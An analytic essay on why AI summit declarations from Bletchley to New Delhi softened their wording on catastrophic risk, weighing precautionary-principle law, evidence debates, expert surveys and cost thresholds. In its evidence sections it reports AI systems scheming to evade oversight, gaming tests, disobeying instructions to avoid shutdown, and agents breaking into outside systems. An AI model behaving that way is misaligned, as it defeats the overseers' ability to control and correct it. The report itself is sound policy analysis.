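Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) recall in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that small island states had already defended the idea in climate negotiations. The states said they could not wait for conclusive proof of global warming because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

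A government that waits to learn more can correct its mistake if the harm is reversible, but if the harm is irreversible, waiting may use up the only chance to prevent it. The same worry is behind the UN panel's evidence dilemma. The principle does not settle how likely a disaster must be before it justifies a given cost.

Druzin and his co-authors, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think international law already requires states to regulate AI. They are writing about human extinction, and Druzin signed the one-sentence warning of 2023. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

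1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, but enough experts are alarmed for it to count as a threat of "serious or irreversible damage".
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. Treaties apply it to chemicals and biotechnology as well as to the environment, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient.
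3. The principle obliges states to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care even when evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life carries a similar duty. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a case against Australia it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.
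5. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but states must regulate dangerous private activities on their territory, including those that could harm people abroad.
6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The article's own footnotes show why the second and third steps are the weakest. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The article also cites one scholar who thinks precaution applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution could help interpret a treaty, but declined to make the party running a risky project prove that the project was safe.

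The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change, and the European human rights judgments on dangerous activities concern things like waste sites and reservoirs. Druzin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI, arguing that courts should interpret the right to life so that it protects people in practice. This is a reasonable argument for extending the law, but it does not show that the law already covers AI.

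On a weaker reading, precaution permits states to act without obliging them to. Even that reading would help a government that wanted to restrict AI. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that governments may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted frontier models could use that ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint.

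Opponents such as the legal scholar John McGinnis answer that AI's benefits are certain but its existential risks are not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by quoting Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts it for potential catastrophes "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the probabilities are missing but draw the opposite conclusion, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof.

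The legal argument is about regulation, so it applies to wording only indirectly. One link is *Tătar v. Romania*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. If a similar duty covered AI, saying nothing about its risks could be a breach.

A government that had signed the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" would find it hard to argue in court that such harm was unforeseeable. Critics of cautious wording might welcome that, but it also gives a government's lawyers a motive to keep such sentences out.

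### Demanding evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, so a policy that relies only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some dangers. This is an objection to the defenders' strongest argument, which was that governments should not assert what they cannot justify.

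Part of the bias comes from companies. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident. Other harms are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Unprecedented disasters are even harder to study, because they leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of that record.

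Casper and colleagues also compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the way industries delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print unlabelled quotations side by side and invite readers to guess the speakers. One quotation is from a cancer doctor who urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024. The resemblance is striking, but it proves less than it seems to because they chose controversies in which the warnings turned out to be right. The same request for evidence would look sensible in a list of scares that came to nothing.

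In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, like nutrition labelling rules. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

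Casper and colleagues do not discuss summit declarations, but their reasoning applies fairly well to such texts. A sentence that acknowledges a possible catastrophe restricts nobody, so it should need less evidence than even a reporting rule. It might also encourage people to look for the danger. Casper and colleagues quote historians of science who found that, in early work on the ozone hole and global warming, predictions of damage led researchers to check for it.

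Narayanan and Kapoor also want monitoring and incident reporting, so the two camps agree on more than the argument about tobacco suggests. They disagree mainly about substantive restrictions, which no summit text has imposed.

### The governance gap

Critics fear that cautious texts create or preserve governance gaps, which are serious risks for which no international rule, institution or agreed threshold exists. Officials need authority to spend time and money on a problem, and a joint text can supply it. If the text leaves the problem out, nobody receives a mandate or budget, and no follow-up meeting has to discuss it.

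The Paris statement illustrates how this could work. It welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and proposed a network of observatories to study jobs. It did not mention catastrophic risk and set up nothing to deal with it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, complained to Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems.

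Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, described a similar contrast between the Bletchley and Paris summits in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Bletchley established the expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report and gave companies a place to present their safety plans. In Paris, he wrote, risk had been "excised". Organisations hurriedly moved safety presentations to hotels around the city, and the newly finished report was discussed in a back room.

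Company promises changed as well. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares those made in Seoul and New Delhi. In Seoul, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In New Delhi, they offered to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the New Delhi promises but said that they "do not yet address the hard questions", such as how companies assess risks before deployment (Asianet Newsable, *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event*).

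In all these cases, stronger wording accompanied stronger action, but the host government's priorities may explain both. Adding a sentence on catastrophe to the Paris statement would not have changed what the French government wanted from the summit.

Someone can believe there is a governance gap without wanting catastrophe put back into summit texts. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake for the Indian summit to cover extreme risk, economic growth and social harms together, because the result would be confused and watered down. He preferred separate talks on the security of the most advanced models. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) also presents small expert gatherings as more promising, with proposals that governments could later adopt at larger ones.

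So far, other intergovernmental texts have not obviously made up for the summits' silence. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued its own New Delhi declaration in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. MK (2026) complained in the newspaper column *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders treated safety as one desirable outcome among several and proposed no restraint on frontier development.

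### False reassurance

The third argument concerns people who were not at the talks:

- People expect governments to warn them about grave dangers.
- When governments meet to discuss AI and publish a text without such a warning, some people conclude that the danger is small or under control.
- The evidence does not support that conclusion.
- So the text misleads them.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told BOOM for its article *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* that people in the corridors at New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", and that none of this reached the official outcome. If he is right, the declaration gave readers no sign of concerns that participants were discussing urgently. But nobody can check what people said in the corridors, and Brakel's institute campaigns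 for governments to take extreme risks from AI more seriously.

News coverage can add to the confusion. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) described the New Delhi declaration as cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation to "devastating new pathogens", but the word "risk" never appears in the declaration. Someone who read only the news story might think dozens of governments had considered engineered diseases and agreed on a response.

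Casper and colleagues come close to the argument with their story about Challenger. But the engineers drew false comfort from a run of successful flights, which was some evidence of safety, whereas the public would have to draw it from a diplomatic text. Few people read such texts, and some who do will distrust them. The critics quoted below mostly assumed that mild official wording lowers people's estimate of a danger, but studies of readers are needed to show whether it does.

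### What critics said about Paris

Several well-known people attacked the Paris statement within days of each other, but they were not all making the same complaint.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley who co-directs the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, called the text's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Shortly before the summit, he had said that AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, The Standard reported. A sentence acknowledging the danger would therefore have been only a small part of what he wanted.

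Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft said "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI and was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An unnamed governance expert wanted more specific wording, saying governments should have declared that they intended to prepare for companies to build, within a few years, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

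In a statement quoted in Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, criticised "appeasing words that lack substance" and called on the next summit to encourage "decisive action". His institute has a stake in the summits and says it played a significant role at those in Britain, South Korea and France (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

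Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quoted a post in which Yoshua Bengio said that science showed major risks arriving soon enough that leaders should take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed this opportunity. He did not criticise the wording in that post. Bengio had no product to promote, but he had led the International AI Safety Report, which the organisers had kept off the main stage.

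Dario Amodei objected to the summit's agenda. In a statement published by Anthropic, the AI company he heads, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects for the next one: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on the economy. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as biological weapons and autonomous AI. His proposals may be good, but he is not neutral, because Anthropic would gain from some of them. It already had a published safety plan, and tighter control of the chip supply chain could slow its Chinese competitors.

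Only Russell, Miotti and the unnamed expert clearly objected that the text left out a particular danger. Their complaint holds only if the organisers could have included it. According to RUSI, the Times reported during the summit that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk. If so, the charge of negligence applies partly to the United States, which then refused to sign the statement.

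People concerned with present harms were dissatisfied too. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared understanding, and that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. The statement left out catastrophic risk but did not use firm language on the subjects that replaced it.

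### What critics said about New Delhi

A year later, critics of the New Delhi declaration put even more weight on missing commitments. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told reporters that it was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". Kak wanted rules that would protect the public from the industry, not stronger warnings about catastrophe. In an essay before the summit, AI Now Institute (2026) recalled that Bletchley's emphasis on existential risks had provoked a debate about refocusing on existing material harms.

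Amnesty International made a similar criticism, pointing to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. It said that voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable regulation, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) blamed the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions. They argue that companies that dominate a summit also decide what words like "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean, so an official text can use these words and still promise very little.

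Brakel and IAPS complained that the declaration left out frontier risks. IAPS called it "notably mild" and contrasted its omission of frontier AI with the Bletchley and Seoul texts and with company leaders' forecasts of AGI within a few years.

Russell's reaction is harder to classify. During the summit he told a reporter that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a "total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). Yet when the New Delhi declaration appeared, he called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said that countries should build on them to develop binding ones. The declaration contains no more about catastrophe than the Paris statement he had condemned. His milder response suggests that by then he cared more about getting any commitments than about how the text described the danger.

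### From words to rules

The main difficulty for critics of cautious wording is that if the governments in New Delhi had copied Bletchley's sentence about catastrophic harm into their declaration and changed nothing else, no company would have had to test a model and no official would have had a new task. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that a declaration is only as good as its follow-through, and that applies however alarming the wording is.

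Britain's experience suggests that strong wording does not necessarily lead to rules. It wrote the first draft of the Bletchley Declaration, but by February 2025 it had adopted only one of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, a national AI institute. More specific promises have not guaranteed results either. When IAPS reviewed the New Delhi summit, several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had not published the safety frameworks they had pledged.

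Critics therefore need to explain how a sentence could lead to a rule. Their most practical answer is that people can notice when governments break a specific promise. Because ministers in Seoul had written down both the task and a deadline, journalists could report that thresholds were missing from the Paris draft. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, plans to track what governments and companies promise at each summit. Embarrassment is a weak penalty, but governments avoid even that when a text only describes further understanding as "important", because they have promised nothing specific.

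A declaration can also create a body, as the Paris text did for energy. For catastrophic risk, that body might be a standing group with a budget and a deadline for proposing thresholds. Most of the declaration's practical effect would then come from creating the group, and an adjective like "catastrophic" would serve mainly to justify it.

Druzin and colleagues suggest a slower route through human rights tribunals, which campaigners already use against governments over climate change. A signed acknowledgement of the danger could then be evidence that a state knew about it. This route depends on judges accepting the contested steps in Druzin and colleagues' argument, and a case could take years.

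All these routes depend on a few governments. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo (2026) that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries cannot force a global discussion. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day the organisers released the declaration with the United States' name on it.

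## How strong the evidence was when the texts were written

Both sides cite the evidence, but it changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so it is fairest to compare each text with the leading expert assessment of its time.

### November 2023

The delegations at Bletchley had no international assessment to consult, because the first one came out of that summit. Its interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared six months later. It stated that AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and a loss of control "could emerge" as AI improved, and that researchers disagreed about how likely these were. Much of the disagreement came from different guesses about how fast AI would advance and how well society would protect itself. Governments probably knew no more than this in November 2023.

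The case for worrying about loss of control was then largely theoretical. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts with Yoshua Bengio as chair, later set out the reasoning. Most goals are harder to achieve if somebody can interfere, so a sufficiently capable system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid interference. One researcher's example was a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch coffee if it were off. In some mathematical models, most of the wrong goals that training could give a very capable system would lead it to seek power or evade control.

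The experts also explained why these models are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the main ones rest on the false assumption that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. And nobody can directly observe a "goal" inside a language model.

Some experimental evidence existed, but it came from simple systems. In one study, researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin. This shows that developers can train a system towards the wrong goal without noticing, but going to the wrong spot in a game is very different from resisting operators.

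On this evidence, the governments at Bletchley were right to write that there was "potential" for catastrophic harm and that risks "may arise". The earlier draft, in which the most significant risks "arise", would have claimed too much. The declaration was about as cautious as the experts' summary six months later. Its main weakness was that it left out how much experts disagreed.

### February 2025

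The first full assessment appeared in January 2025, the month before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, including China, France, India and the United States, nominated experts to advise on it. Its contributors included people who did not expect disaster, such as Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers.

The evidence on misuse had become more specific. In tests of planning the production of biological weapons, one general-purpose system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. Its developer raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". But a real attempt would still have required a lot of other resources and expertise, and much of the relevant research was classified. AI systems could also handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-sponsored groups were exploring how to use these systems.

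The experts defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They broadly agreed that the systems of the time couldn't cause this, but disagreed about how likely it was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. They also didn't assume that every loss of control would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

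If AI advanced extremely rapidly, they could not rule out that it would become capable of undermining human control within several years. If progress was slower, they thought this unlikely. They listed ten capabilities that might matter in combination, including deception, hacking and copying itself. OpenAI had tested its o1 model for all ten or had others do so, and one outside organisation found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which means pursuing goals by evading oversight.

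The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, and the assessment was out of date before it appeared. In the meantime, OpenAI had released test results for its next model, o3, which did much better at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that one result was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He advised readers to keep the newer results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

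Here the experts also described the evidence dilemma for policymakers. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. So the dilemma gives governments a reason to look for evidence sooner and to decide in advance what they would do if they found it, but no general reason to act early.

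The evidence of catastrophic risk therefore grew between Bletchley and Paris, while the subject disappeared from the summit text, so thin evidence cannot explain the omission. The French government almost certainly knew about the assessment, because its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, had signed a joint foreword to it with her British counterpart. They wrote that it laid the foundation for important discussions at the Paris summit, and they hoped for action to "collectively master the risks of AI".

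The drafters could accurately have written that existing AI could not escape human control, that experts disagreed about the next several years, and that there was growing evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological weapons. Nobody who accepted the assessment could have called these statements alarmist.

### February 2026

The next edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), a week before officials in Brussels circulated the draft of the New Delhi declaration. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that criminals and attackers associated with states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

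The evidence on biological weapons was harder to interpret. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Those results were weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models would help. Nobody knew how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop an attacker.

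On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks." A defender of the New Delhi declaration could quote that sentence. But Bengio and colleagues also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This weakens the reassurance, because tests are the main way to find out what a system can do.

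They also explained that, besides a model's abilities, much of the danger depends on how important the systems it works with are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself onto new machines, while a customer service chatbot could not. People choose how to deploy AI, and competition can push them to grant more access than is wise. The experts thought there was still too little evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of current systems would grow into a real risk of losing control.

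This assessment, too, was soon outdated. It covered research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that took a person about half an hour. That figure no longer holds, and the statement about "current systems" describes the models of 2025.

India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the Seoul ministers had promised to work on. The declaration from the summit India hosted that month does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its drafters may have had diplomatic reasons for leaving them out, but the Indian government had already endorsed stronger language elsewhere.

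### July 2026

The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue began in Geneva. Its 40 members wrote it in a personal capacity and broadly agreed on the contents, though no member had to endorse every point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) made these claims about the gravest risks:

- AI is improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".
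- There are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and there is growing evidence that some already do.
- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.
- In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The first claim is more cautious than it sounds, because the panel gave no probability and did not say what would count as catastrophic. Its examples of misuse range from fraud, most of which is not catastrophic, to biotechnology. The second claim is firmer, but it concerns disobedience, which usually does little harm. Scientists can also be unable to guarantee that something won't happen even when it is very unlikely. The claim is worrying because companies are giving these agents more power to act while nobody has a reliable way to check them. The panel wrote that the risk of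 losing control "grows significantly" as companies do this.

The strongest new evidence concerned hacking. In the spring of 2026, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. AI agents' success rate on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The January 2025 finding that AI could manage hacking tasks of low and medium complexity is therefore obsolete. The same skill helps defenders repair their software, so the panel did not conclude that attackers would benefit more than defenders.

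Biological weapons were still one of the gaps in the evidence. Studies showed that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens. But the panel said the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic were poorly understood.

Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot guarantee the absence of catastrophic harm. The panel's report had said only that there was no guarantee against agents violating instructions. Bengio's broader claim is a reasonable inference, but the panel did not make it. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high. That is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and evidence alone cannot settle it. UN News' *‘The science is here’* puts her remark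 in the same sentence as a statement from the report, so a reader could easily mistake it for one of the panel's findings.

The panel also described the evidence dilemma differently. In the two earlier assessments, the experts had warned that governments that acted too soon might adopt useless or harmful measures. The panel put more stress on the danger of delay, but it still acknowledged the other side of the dilemma, that governments acting now would lack a sufficient scientific basis.

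Incidents that companies disclosed during 2026 showed that AI systems also evaded control outside artificial experiments. Most earlier examples came from experiments that researchers had designed to look for such behaviour. In the new incidents, agents broke instructions and entered other people's computer systems in ways that nobody had planned, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

None of the incidents came close to causing mass deaths. They show that agents sometimes do what their developers forbid and that safeguards can fail to stop them, but not that an agent could keep control from people determined to regain it. The panel made a similar distinction in its September brief.

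Governments in Geneva therefore had much stronger evidence than those at Bletchley. The UN's own panel had used the word "catastrophic" days earlier. Catastrophic risk may be missing from the Dialogue's points of convergence because governments disagreed, but a lack of scientific findings cannot explain its absence.

### What 272 experts expected

None of these assessments gave a probability of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This helps remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question and makes experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

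The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years.

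They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With no new efforts, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts | 95% confidence interval | Chance with practical efforts |
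|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a whole civilisation, so these are not estimates of human extinction. The financial threshold is far easier to reach than the others. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A long wave of cyberattacks could count as catastrophic by causing more than $100 billion in losses, without the mass deaths or threat of social collapse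 that the word usually implies.

The percentages cannot be added up either, because many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur.

The averages also hide sharp disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel put a risk at 2% and the rest at 60%, the average would be 13.6%, which is close to no one's estimate. The confidence intervals in the table do not show this disagreement, because they measure uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of opinion.

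Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Participants rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that concern them most. They were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts. The researchers mention all these weaknesses.

The experts in the study gave their answers before the New Delhi summit, but the results came out after it, in June 2026, so only the governments that met in Geneva could have used them.

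### Lower numbers from forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these are for a disaster that kills about 800 million people, 800 times the death toll used in the Delphi study. Participants in one of these tournaments, published in 2023, also put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

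One person could consistently hold both sets of views. Suppose the chance of a disaster shrinks steadily as its size increases, so that P(deaths > *D*) is proportional to *D*^−a. A 21% chance of more than a million deaths then implies about a 0.7% chance of more than 800 million if *a* is 0.5, and about 0.03% if *a* is 1. Both fall near or within the forecasters' range, so the gap between the two groups' numbers doesn't prove that they disagree. They still might, because nobody has measured *a* for AI and many of the Delphi experts may have been thinking of money instead of deaths.

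Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than do superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events. This could mean that specialists exaggerate the danger of what they study, or that superforecasters know too little about it.

Past predictions of AI progress help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had expected. Bengio had been surprised by o3 a few months before. People who expect slow progress tend to give a low probability to disasters that require very capable systems, so their errors about speed are a reason to doubt the lowest estimates.

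This argument has limits. Specialists were surprised as well, which gives little reason to trust their predictions of what AI will do next. Someone can also underestimate the technology and still be right about its dangers, because companies may fix problems or governments may step in. A forecaster's mistake about a mathematics competition therefore doesn't show that their forecast about mass deaths is wrong.

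### How likely is likely enough?

Governments often prepare for events that will probably never happen, such as a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. A simple rule gives the probability at which preparing for an AI catastrophe becomes worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the expected loss that preparation would remove, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost if

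*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The table shows how probable a catastrophe causing a loss of $10 trillion must be under different assumptions. That loss is equivalent to a million deaths if each life is valued at $10 million. The last row instead uses the lowest financial loss that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

| Loss (*L*) | Share removed (*r*) | Cost (*C*) | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
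| $10 trillion | 10% | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 45% | $100 billion | 2.2% |
| $100 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% |

A government that accepts the first row can justify a $1 billion programme, such as research, testing and incident reporting, if it thinks the probability is above one in a thousand. It doesn't have to choose between an expert who says 1% and another who says 20%, because both estimates are above that threshold. Whether a $100 billion programme is justified depends on which estimate the government accepts.

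The third row uses a more optimistic value for *r*. Experts in the Delphi study estimated that practical efforts would cut the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a reduction of a little under half. But the researchers deliberately left the efforts vague, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

The last row shows why a probability has to be matched with the right loss. Multiplying the Delphi study's 21% by a loss of $10 trillion treats every catastrophe in the study as 100 times worse than the minimum that counted as one.

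A sceptic can reply that *p* is unknowable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue for extinction, and that an invented number is still invented when it is put into a formula. Advocates of preparation answer that a government only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold, and that a government which does nothing is in effect assuming it is below. That answer works fairly well when the threshold is 0.1% and the danger has a known mechanism, such as AI-assisted hacking, but badly if people can make *L* as large as they like. At $10 million a life, 800 million deaths come to $8,000 trillion, many times the yearly output of the world economy. A $1 billion programme would then pass the test at a probability of about one in 800,000, and so would programmes against countless other imaginable disasters, more than any government could pay for.

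The sceptic also replies that *C* is usually too low because it covers only government spending. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion to administer but also slows useful applications of AI enough to reduce world output, roughly $110 trillion a year, by a tenth of a percent for one year. The true cost is then about $111 billion, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 11%. This objection is strong against broad restrictions on developing AI, but much weaker against testing or incident reporting, which need not slow much down.

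The formula is less useful for judging a sentence in a declaration. A warning costs very little to write, but it may also have almost no effect. Suppose negotiating it took $1 million of officials' time and it reduced the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe by a hundred-thousandth. The catastrophe would then need a probability above 1% to justify the effort, a stricter test than the one for the $1 billion programme. Nobody knows the real value of *r* for a sentence, but governments do not need it to report accurately what their own experts have told them.

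## Whether softer wording won more signatures

Defenders of the mild summit texts often argue that fewer governments would have signed a declaration that dwelt on catastrophe, and perhaps neither the United States nor China. If they are right, stronger texts should have fewer signatories, and the governments that did not sign should have objected to the wording on risk. The lists of signatories fit the first prediction fairly well, but there is much less support for the second.

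### Six texts and their endorsers

The last two texts in this table date from autumn 2026, and governments issued them outside the summit series.

| Text | Strongest wording on grave risk | Endorsers | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
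| Paris, February 2025 | None | About 60, including the EU | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| Paris, November 2026 | "loss of control" and misuse involving weapons of mass destruction | 9 countries | No | No |

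Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The version on Stubb's website, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not use the word "catastrophic". It says that frontier AI "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". It states as fact that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and entered real computer systems without permission, but it attributes the larger worry, that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, to "leading scientists and executives".

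Their demands went well beyond those of any summit text. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

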